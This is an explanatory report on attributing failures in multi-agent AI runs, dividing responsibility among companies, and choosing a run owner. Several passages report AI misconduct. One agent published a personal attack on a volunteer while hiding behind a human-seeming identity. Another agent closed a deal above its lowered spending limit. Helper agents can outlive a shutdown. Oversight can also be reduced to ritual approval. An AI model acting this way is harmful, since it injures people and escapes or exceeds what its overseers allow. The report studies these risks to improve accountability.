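*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a small neural network trained on thousands of labelled failures, rather than using a language model to reason about the run. The network represents each step as a list of numbers and adjusts these using the steps before and after it. It handles earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps provide context while later ones show consequences. It then combines each agent's steps into a profile of that agent and uses the profile to reassess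 each step. It outputs a probability of fault for every agent and every step.

The scores vary a great deal between benchmarks:

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | Who&When, hand-designed teams | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DCFA, average over six models | Who&When, hand-designed teams | Not reported | 20.7% |
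| DCFA, average over six models | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Not reported | 44.8% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon, without further training | Who&When, all teams | 45.7% | 20.1% |

These rows are not a fair ranking, because DCFA uses the correct answer to the task, EMFA does not, and ASCon trained on other runs from TracerTraj. Small differences also mean little on a benchmark of this size. EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy on the hand-designed teams by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs out of 58.

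ASCon's step accuracy fell by about two-thirds when Jiang and colleagues moved it to Who&When. But giving ASCon's probabilities to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22% to 43%.

### What a high score can hide

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow, so researchers often create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the first benchmark, contains 12,326 such failures. Its developers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the injected error turned success into failure. The labels are unusually reliable because the original run shows what would have happened without the error.

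Injected errors can also leave accidental clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the injected error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, found it 58.8% of the time, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did about the same.

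Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. But their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, because the models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that looked only at the words in one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier did better on injected errors, but it found 20.0% of the failures that agents had produced naturally, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

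Failures between different companies' agents will mostly arise naturally, so scores on injected errors are a poor guide to them. TracerTraj, where ASCon did so well, also came from an automated process that included injected errors. This may partly explain why ASCon did worse on Who&When, although the tasks and agents differ too.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the more basic objection that reading only a finished trace can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. To support a claim about causes, they argue, the investigator should restore the run to the point in question, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue, or use a method that such experiments have already shown to be accurate. EMFA and DCFA define the error by what would have happened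 after a correction, but they have a language model predict that outcome instead of rerunning the agent with the correction.

Even a real replay can differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

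An investigator who had compared only the copies would have found perfect agreement and trusted a faulty replay. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final result was the same in every case. An exact replay may be impossible with a vendor-hosted model, because the same request can produce different answers.

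### When the agents belong to different companies

No attribution benchmark seems to use agents run by different companies. Researchers ran the whole systems themselves for Who&When and TraceElephant. *Who&When Pro* covers 15 agent frameworks, but it too gives the investigator a single record of the whole run. The closest match is a set of runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, in which agents had separate principals and private documents. However, the same researchers still ran every agent, and they aimed to catalogue kinds of failure. Any accuracy figure for a dispute between vendors is therefore an extrapolation.

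The closest available match to X's position is TraceElephant's outputs-only test, which identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that such a test suits agents on someone else's platform, though they think it has limited value for repairing a system. X would probably do worse, because the investigating agent in the test saw every component's output at every step, whereas X sees only the messages that reach it.

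X has one advantage because it may not need to identify the exact step. To make a complaint, it only has to know which company's agent was at fault, and there are just three companies to consider.

The larger problem arises when nobody can combine the companies' records, which Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. The step at fault may then be missing from X's records, but EMFA and ASCon would still pick an agent and a step from those records. A method for use between companies should be able to output that the cause lies outside the available records.

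The companies could reach different conclusions even with a complete joined trace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that investigators can attribute the same failure differently depending on how they represent the trace, for example as a flat log or as a graph. X, Y and Z would therefore have to agree on a format and a method as well as a definition.

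Replay is harder still. X can't restart Y's agent, and if Y restarts it, X has to trust Y's report of the result. By then Y's agent may have new memories, and its vendor may have replaced the model.

The marketplace could perhaps organise replays for the companies. Each company would save its agent's state at every handoff. After a failure, each would rerun its agent in a test mode, with no real orders or bookings. The marketplace would pass the messages between the agents, changing one message at a time. No company would have to reveal its agent's instructions.

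Because agents can act differently on each attempt, the marketplace would need many replays. Suppose parts arrived late in 15 of 20 replays with the original, ambiguous wording, but in only 1 of 20 with the clearer wording. This would be good evidence that the wording matters in general, but weaker evidence that it caused the original failure, since parts still arrived on time in 5 replays with the ambiguous wording.

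At their current accuracy, these methods are useful for debugging, where an engineer can check a suggestion and move on if it's wrong, but they are a weak basis for accusing another company. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 5's result in Xu and Gao's test suggests that a stronger model is not always enough.

### Failures with several causes, or none

Who&When and TraceElephant both give each failure a single label. Qi and colleagues found in their survey that most attribution methods also assume one cause with one effect. Who&When Pro builds this assumption into its data, because each of its failures is a successful run with one error added.

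Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure when they can mark as many as they like. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called MP-Bench, for which three experienced engineers examined 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked as a cause of failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The engineers sometimes disagreed about how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

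The researchers deliberately gave the engineers no shared definition of a correct run, which probably explains some of the disagreement. TraceElephant's annotators had a shared definition and agreed fairly well.

MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by how many engineers marked them, and scores a model by how closely its ranking matches, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed teams and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That seems partly right, but a ranking earns credit for being roughly correct, and in TraceElephant, where the experts settled on one answer, the best method still missed the step about two-thirds of the time.

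Some failures would have no single decisive error even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that, besides the mix-up over dates, Z's agent had sent the parts to X's old address. Correcting only the date would still have sent the parts to the wrong place, and correcting only the address would still have left them late, so neither error is decisive. The point of no return is still Y's omitted read-back, so Z is not at fault, even though its mistake alone would have ruined the order.

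Small delays cause even stranger results. Suppose three agents act one after another and each adds a day that it could have avoided, with no way to make up lost time later. The answer then depends on how much delay the buyer can absorb:

| Delay the buyer can absorb | Decisive error | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The first agent's delay |
| One day | None | The second agent's delay |
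| Two days | The first agent's delay | The third agent's delay |

The agents behave identically in all three rows. Only the buyer's stock of spare parts differs, and the agents may have no information about it.

Wang and colleagues extend the definition of a decisive error to runs that no single correction can rescue. In those runs, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of their examples, a team of agents had to find a missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and a third agent invented an answer from them. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the invented answer because correcting it helped most. With the three delays, however, each correction saves exactly one day, so their rule produces a tie. If X cares only whether the parts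 arrive on time, no single correction reduces the failure.

Another approach accepts more than one answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses labels that can contain several agents and several steps, and counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of them. This suits the original parts order, where correcting either X's message or Y's omission would have been enough. But the labels can't show that two mistakes both needed correcting, as with the wrong date and the wrong address.

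A more complete label would list every smallest set of corrections that would have saved the run. For the original order, one set contains only X's message and the other only Y's read-back. With the wrong address added, each set also needs a correction to Z's step. If there are three one-day delays and the buyer can accept one day, correcting any two would be enough. The list would not show how much each company contributed, which requires a graded measure of responsibility.

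A task may also fail without any agent making a mistake, as in the version of the parts order where Y's agent reads the deadline back word for word and every agent follows the rules. The most useful fix would then be to the marketplace's order form, but a method that can only name an agent and a step can't identify the form as the problem.

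## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed ways to calculate how much each party contributed to a failure. These methods give different results, partly because people use the word "responsible" to mean at least four things.

### Causing, blame, answering and paying

A company *causes* an outcome if the outcome depended on what the company did, even if only in combination with what others did. It is *to blame* if it also knew, or should have known, that the outcome might happen and could reasonably have acted differently. It is *answerable* if somebody has the right to demand an explanation from it, and *liable* if it has to pay for the harm or put it right.

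Causing an outcome, answering for it and paying for it can fall to different parties. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example about a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty. The strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage but owes nobody an explanation. A military commander may have to answer for soldiers' mistakes because of rank alone, and an insurer pays for accidents it did nothing to cause.

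Cranefield and Oren also imagine a rescue robot that delivers supplies late after an earthquake. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new map when it met an obstacle. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The robot answers for the delay by explaining its decision, and the operator changes the rule without needing to blame the robot.

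In the parts order, X's ambiguous wording and Y's acceptance without a read-back both caused the delay. Y seems more to blame, because its agent skipped a check that the marketplace required. X's purchasing manager may have to answer to the factory for the missing parts despite never having seen the order. Who pays depends on the contracts and the law.

### How close each act came to being decisive

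The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when there are more contributors than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test no vote caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get around this by asking how much else would have to change before one party's act became decisive. If k is the smallest number of such changes, then

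degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A party whose act was not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1.

Suppose X has three agents check every large order, and its software cancels an order if at least two of them object. All three pass a bad order. The first agent could not have stopped the order by objecting alone. But if one of the other agents had objected, the first agent's decision would have determined whether the order was cancelled, so k is 1 and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the other two.

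Each degree measures how close one party came to being able to prevent the outcome, regardless of the other parties' degrees. The three degrees add up to 1.5, so they can't be shares of a single total.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a related legal test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with this approach. Under Wright's test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Any two passes were enough to let the bad order through, and each agent's pass was a necessary part of such a pair, so all three agents count as causes. The test on its own does not assign degrees of responsibility.

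The degree of responsibility depends on how much detail the investigator includes in the model. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her degree is 1/2 if the model includes only who threw, but it can rise to 1 if the model also includes whose rock hit. Two companies could agree on every fact about a run and still calculate different degrees because they modeled it in different detail.

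### Shares that add up

To divide a bill, the companies need numbers that add up to the total. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gets such numbers from the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the gains or costs of joint action.

The method first gives each possible group of agents a value based on what that group could have achieved. With the three checking agents, a group's value is 1 if it could have stopped the bad order and 0 if it could not. One agent alone has a value of 0, and any two or more have a value of 1. The agents can join the group one at a time in six different sequences, and in each, the second agent to join raises the group's value from 0 to 1. Each agent comes second in two of the six sequences, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

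In general, with n parties and a value v(S) for every group S, party j's share is

Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

where the sum covers every group S that includes j, and |S| is the number of parties in it.

Friedenberg and Halpern use this rule because it is the only one that meets three conditions. First, the shares add up to the blame of the whole group. Second, renaming the parties doesn't change their shares. Third, if a party adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large in the former scenario.

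The two measures respond differently when X changes the number of objections needed to stop an order:

| Objections needed | Degree of each agent | Sum of degrees | Shapley share of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Three | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The same figures apply when three agents each delay the parts by a day, except that corrections are counted instead of objections. If the buyer can absorb a one-day delay, two of the three delays must be corrected, so each agent has a degree of 1/2 and a share of 1/3. Unlike the search for a decisive error, neither measure singles out one agent because of how many spare parts the buyer has.

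The Shapley shares are the same in every row of the table, even though each agent could have stopped the order alone in the top row and needed the other two in the bottom row. The shares also shrink if X adds more checkers. If thirty agents all pass the order, each has a share of 1/30, but each still has degree 1 if one objection would have stopped it. The degree is therefore better for judging whether a checker's work mattered, and the share is more useful for splitting a cost.

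Applied to the parts order, the measures give these results:

| Version of the order | Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Degree | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Z also uses an old address | Degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Z also uses an old address | Shapley share | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In the version with the old address, Z gets most of the total because only Z could have corrected the address, whereas either X or Y could have cleared up the date. Yet Z bears no responsibility under the point-of-no-return test. The Shapley value also assigns smaller shares to companies whose mistakes another company could have caught. Whether that is fair depends on whether the other company had promised to catch them.

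### What each party knew and could have done

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of *blame* as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted. Unlike the previous two measures, blame therefore depends on what the party knew.

Suppose one of the checking agents didn't know X's rule. It thought it equally likely that one or two objections were needed, and it expected the other two agents to pass the order either way. If one objection was enough, its own pass was decisive and has degree 1. If two were needed, its degree is 1/2. Its blame is therefore

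0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The agent's degree of blame is higher than its actual degree of responsibility, 0.5, because the agent thought its decision might matter more than it did. Blame can also be lower than responsibility. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

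Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what a party should have known instead of what it did know. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's dangerous side effect bears no blame when judged by the doctor's own beliefs, but may bear a great deal when judged by what the doctor should have known, if the medical literature documents the effect well. This version suits AI agents better because an investigator can ask what the company that deployed the agent should have known, without having to determine what the agent believed.

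The results can still look wrong. Suppose Y should have known that one buyer in ten uses "deadline" for the arrival date. Accepting an ambiguous order without a read-back makes the parts late in those cases and does no harm in the others, so Y's degree of blame is 0.1. That seems low for a company that skipped an easy and compulsory check. The calculation reflects how likely the harm looked but leaves out the duty to check, and Friedenberg and Halpern leave such norms to future work.

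They do add the cost of acting differently, along with the possibility of acting together. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, and therefore overfishes too. An earlier definition, which considers one person's options at a time, gives each fisherman almost no blame, because none of them could have saved the fish alone. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask what the group could have done, and at what cost:

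group blame = δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is the highest value the formula gives for any feasible plan. The fishermen have little blame if they share no common language, because c is then high, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a system of fines.

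The three checking agents are in a similar position if each knows that two objections are needed and expects the others to pass the order. Suppose that any group of two or three could have conferred at a cost of 40, that conferring would certainly have stopped the order, and that N is 100. The group's blame is then 0.6, and the Shapley value gives each agent 0.2. Each agent's share rises as the cost of communication falls, because the agents have less excuse for not conferring.

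A party can bear some blame even if it acted correctly. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a seven-member committee that votes down a good bill, a member who voted for the bill still gets a blame score of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. An otherwise similar member who voted against it gets 0.073.

These calculations allow each party only one action, but an agent may take hundreds during a run. They also need a probability and a cost for every alternative. Two companies in a dispute would probably argue about those inputs rather than the formula, though that might at least show them where they disagree.

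### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson used "the problem of many hands" to mean that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He prefers to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly. He rejects the two common answers of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation.

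The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and describes cases of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are too hasty and result mainly from the method of analysis. The degrees above support this reply, since every checker who passed the bad order has some responsibility, though none could have stopped it alone.

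Responsibility is often divided among the companies. X is responsible for an unclear term and Y for a missing confirmation, but both may refuse responsibility for three lost days of production. Under an arrangement that holds each company responsible only for its own part, several small faults will come to light, but no one will have to answer for the delay.

Besides the problem of many hands, in which too many people could be blamed, AI adds what Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are usually responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience and nobody can predict what it will do, there may be no human who can fairly take the blame.

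*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises the main replies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm, so an arrangement might close one and leave another open. Königs doubts that the gaps are a real problem. Tigard argues that there is no gap if responsibility includes putting things right in future. Goetze thinks people can take responsibility for a machine's conduct because of their connection to it, even if they are not at fault.

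Deployers also know that their agents are unpredictable. Y can foresee that its agent will sometimes misread a word, even if it cannot foresee how the agent will read a particular one. Y can therefore be to blame for deploying the agent without a safeguard. This reply applies better to familiar kinds of error than to entirely new ones.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) proposes a "Downstream Principle" for tracing responsibility through a chain. Under this principle, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. If X's agent places an order with Y's agent, Y's agent is responsible for accepting the order, and X's agent is responsible for relying on that acceptance. Each agent's owner is ultimately responsible for that agent.

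The rule always produces an answer, but it puts the final responsibility on the end user, who often has the least information. X could not see how Y's agent read the deadline. Burgess allows negligence to shift responsibility, and that exception may decide most of the difficult cases.

### When decisions outrun the people who check them

Two papers from 2026 argue that responsibility can disappear altogether. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider companies where AI agents write software, automatic tests check it and a person approves each change. They say there is a responsibility vacuum if a decision takes effect but nobody had both of two things:

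- *authority*, meaning the formal right to make the decision
- *capacity*, meaning the ability to understand the decision and how it might go wrong in the time available

The argument assumes that the number of decisions needing approval each day can grow beyond any fixed number that a person can properly check. It also assumes that a person must formally approve each decision, that nobody is responsible for decisions in batches, that the company values speed over careful checking, and that authority applies to each decision separately, not to the system as a whole.

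Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that if G is far above H, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer sees that the automatic tests have passed and signs. More tests can make this worse by giving the reviewer more reassuring signals and less reason to look at the work. In their illustration, the software that coordinates the agents treats a job as finished, without checking its quality, if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has twice confirmed that the job is done.

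The assumption that G can outgrow H is plausible for software but less certain for purchasing, since X needs a limited number of parts. But if X's agents place 400 orders a day and a careful check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer working eight hours can check 40 orders carefully or spend 72 seconds on each of the 400.

For an order that nobody has had time to understand, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But that doesn't mean careful checking must stop altogether. The reviewer could check the 40 riskiest of the 400 orders and let the rest through, which would leave a vacuum for 360. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some threshold, proper checking suddenly becomes impossible, even in part, but they neither derive nor measure this.

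A lack of understanding at the moment of approval doesn't remove all blame either. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. The driver is still to blame because that belief was unacceptable. Similarly, a manager who lets agents place 400 orders a day with one reviewer has the authority to make that decision and the time to understand it. If some unchecked orders go wrong, the manager can be to blame for that decision without having seen any of them.

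The argument excludes this manager by assuming that nobody is responsible for batches or for the system. Romanchuk and Bondar recognise this, and suggest that a company could slow the agents down, openly accept that the system acts on its own, or make someone responsible for decisions in bulk. Their result is therefore a good objection to giving one person a button to press 400 times a day, but it doesn't show that nobody can be responsible for the 400 orders.

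When several companies are involved, the definition covers cases that the argument does not. The records of the parts order were split among three companies, so no single party would have had both the authority and the information to judge the whole transaction, even with one order a week, plenty of time and more reviewers at X.

### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga present a theorem. They model a group of people and AI agents in which some influence others, and ask whether anyone can divide responsibility for every type of outcome into individual shares that meet four conditions:

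| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only parties whose actions affected the outcome get a share |
| Foreseeability bound | No party's share exceeds the probability it could have given the outcome when it acted |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party's share is above some minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

They measure an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in a feedback loop that includes at least one person. According to their central lemma, there is some type of outcome that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ.

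The rest is arithmetic. If the loop has n members and only they can affect the outcome, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). The shares can add up to 1 only if this number is at least 1, so a complete division is impossible whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n

With three members and Λ = 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.

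The proof also needs some technical assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of following its supervisor and acting on its own, and the feedback in the loop must die down rather than grow. The theorem doesn't apply if influence runs in only one direction, so it is of little use for the parts order, where work passed from X to Y to Z with no person in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples from medicine and financial trading fall below the threshold, and their example from government has no loop. The trading example exceeds the threshold only when they raise the autonomy of its imagined agents.

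The arithmetic is correct, but the lemma is not. Its proof limits how much information a member has about the outcome, then wrongly treats this as a limit on the probability that the member can give it. Suppose a loop of three highly autonomous members delivers late 90% of the time, and no member's knowledge or actions change that figure more than slightly. Each member has almost no special information but can still foresee a late delivery with a probability of about 0.9. The members can then each take a third of the responsibility, and all four conditions hold. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, which the lemma leaves out.

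The foreseeability bound can leave most of the responsibility for a rare accident unassigned, even when the AI agent has no autonomy. Suppose a person and a fully obedient AI agent together take a 1% risk of an accident, and the accident happens. Neither could have given it a probability above 1%, so the bound limits each share to 1% and the total to 2%. By this standard, a driver who knowingly runs a small risk can never be mainly responsible for a crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a complete division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and for rare accidents they don't.

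Y's blame of 0.1 for skipping the read-back looked too low for the same reason. A small chance of harm can make an action less reckless, but that doesn't mean most of the responsibility for the harm belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 artificial groups and found no exceptions to the threshold. But the program calculated the missing responsibility from the theorem's formula, so the test could only confirm that the program matched the formula. As they acknowledge, the test is not evidence about real systems.

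### Responsibility assigned in advance

Organisations often name someone to answer for an outcome before anything has gone wrong. Cranefield and Oren call this forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to carry out a task, as opposed to backward-looking responsibility for what has already happened. Naming someone in advance avoids the responsibility vacuum if that person answers for the whole system and has enough time and information to supervise it. X's manager can't understand 400 orders a day, but can set an acceptable rate of late deliveries, monitor the actual rate and stop the agents if it rises.

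In Tibebu and Shemtaga's framework, naming an overseer breaks the conditions if the overseer has no effect on the outcome. That is reasonable for someone who has the title but no power. But an overseer who can cancel orders does affect the outcome, even from outside the loop. The theorem requires a type of outcome that no outsider can influence. The proof that one always exists is based on the fact that an outsider's action leaves the members' decision rules unchanged, but the action can still change the information those rules use. A real power to stop the run therefore gives the overseer something to answer for and also undermines the theorem.

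*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) warns about "nominal responsibility", in which the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene. Cranefield and Oren describe a safeguard from Baldoni and colleagues, under which an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and can state what resources it needs before accepting them. The same rule would suit a company. Before agreeing to answer for on-time arrival, Y could insist on choosing the freight.

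Naming someone in advance settles who has to answer for a failure, and a contract can settle who has to pay, but neither can make anyone guilty. If the failure was unforeseeable, the person named may owe an explanation and a remedy without deserving blame. Some people will find that unsatisfying, especially after a serious injury. Danaher has described this as a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

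Dividing responsibility also requires being able to identify the people responsible. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangement itself changes. They examined a case in which an agent built with OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person who ran it.

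*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law to deal with AI agents that have no traceable owner. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. A court could similarly take an AI agent's operating funds, without deciding whether the agent is conscious or deserves blame. This would help victims only if the agent had money the court could find.

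## Who should be in charge of the whole run

A *run owner* is the party with the duty and the power to watch, stop and repair a run as a whole. The role is separate from liability. A court might rule next year that Company Y must pay for Company X's lost production, but that ruling wouldn't give anyone a reason to check the freight booking before the parts leave, or the right to change it. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) separates four questions about agents: what each party may do, who has the power to halt it, who holds the evidence afterwards, and who bears the cost, which is the only one of the four about liability.

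### What the owner has to do

In the parts order, the job would have looked like this:

| Duty | In the parts order |
|---|---|
| Keep the original request | Hold on to "parts at the factory by 14 March", and not only the word "deadline" |
| State what counts as done | A delivery scan at X's factory |
| Watch progress | Compare the expected arrival date with the request |
| Stop the run | Hold the order before the parts leave |
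| Withdraw authority | Cancel the buying agent's permission to agree to anything further |
| Undo or compensate | Cancel the freight, pay any fee, buy the parts elsewhere |
| Notify those affected | Warn the factory, and tell Y and Z what went wrong |

Agents easily lose the original request as they pass work along. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks from one agent to another. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. Current agents comply with nearly anything their safety rules allow, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without any agent querying it.

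Under their framework, an agent may hand over only work whose result somebody can check. If a task is too vague to check, the agent splits it into pieces that can be checked. "Parts at the factory by 14 March" would easily meet this requirement, but the check has to be passed on with the work. X had that goal but gave Z only a freight job.

Shutting down one agent may not stop the whole run. Reid and colleagues point out that any helper agents it started may keep running. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every helper and giving each one a limited lifespan in case the signal fails.

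Developers and deployers each hold part of this power. The developer has to build the stop control outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with it, and should also provide ways to slow or pause the agent as well as end it. If the developer of Y's agent never built a pause, Y can't offer one to X. The deployer decides what triggers each response. Whoever controls the systems the agent acts in has to be able to reverse its effects there.

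Withdrawing an agent's authority is different from stopping the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically.

Expiry ends permissions that people forget to revoke, but it doesn't help when a permission turns out to be wrong before it expires. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. A few days into the negotiations, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. An agent should therefore check its authority again before every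 consequential action.

Even flawless permissions would apply only within X. X can cancel its order if the terms allow, but it can't withdraw the authority Y has given Y's agent.

### Commitments that nobody can take back

The hardest duty to perform across companies is undoing what has happened. Once an agent commits to a deal with another company, that company acts on it, for example by shipping goods, setting stock aside or hiring its own subcontractors. The first company then can't reverse the deal alone. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility". The company has to ask for cooperation, use a dispute procedure or take legal action, all of which happen at human speed. X can't take back shared data alone either, because it has no control over what Y does with a document once Y has it.

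X had fewer options in the parts order after each commitment. Before Y accepted, X could have reworded the order at no charge. Once Y had reserved the parts and Z had booked the freight, a change would have required their consent and perhaps a fee. After the parts left on 14 March, nobody could make up the lost days.

One remedy is a clearance period, a short delay before a deal becomes final, during which either principal can step in. But if the freight takes three days, a one-day clearance period could make parts late that would otherwise have arrived on time. A clearance period makes most sense for large or unusual orders.

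Tomašev and colleagues propose that the parties agree on remedies before work begins. The contract could set the compensation for a cancelled task and name a backup agent to take over if the first one misses a checkpoint. It could also require a neutral party to hold the payment in escrow until someone has verified the result. If a failed step can be undone, software can reassign the work automatically. If it can't be undone and the task is critical, the run should stop at once or go to a human.

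These arrangements protect payments better than they protect production. An escrow account can return the price of the parts to X, but a day without production may cost X many times that price.

### Five candidates

A good owner knows how the run is going, can stop it, can put it right, and has a reason to bother. No candidate is strong on all four:

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to stop | Ability to repair | Incentive |
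|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal who started the run | Knows the goal but sees little of the others' work | Its own agent, and the order if the terms allow | Can change the plan or pay for an alternative | Strong, because it suffers the loss |
| The operator of the coordinating agent | Knows the plan and its direct partners | Can stop handing out work | Can reassign work | Depends on its contract |
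| The platform where the agents meet | Sees the handoffs it carries, but not what each party needs | Can freeze deals and suspend agents | Refunds, dispute rulings, new rules | Mixed, if it earns money from completed deals |
| Every participant, for its own segment | Detailed, but only about its own work | Its own agent | Its own work | Strong for its segment and weak for the rest |
| A named person | Whatever the person's employer can see | Whatever the employer allows | Whatever the employer allows | Strong, though partly from fear of blame |

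In the parts order, X is both the principal and the operator of the coordinating agent. If X instead hired a purchasing service whose agent looked for sellers, X would still be the principal, but the service would be the operator. The service would know who was working on the order, but it would lose money from a stopped production line only if its contract with X said so.

A coordinator can also take on too much. Tomašev and colleagues apply "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to coordinating agents as well as people. A central agent that watches every task can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole arrangement fails.

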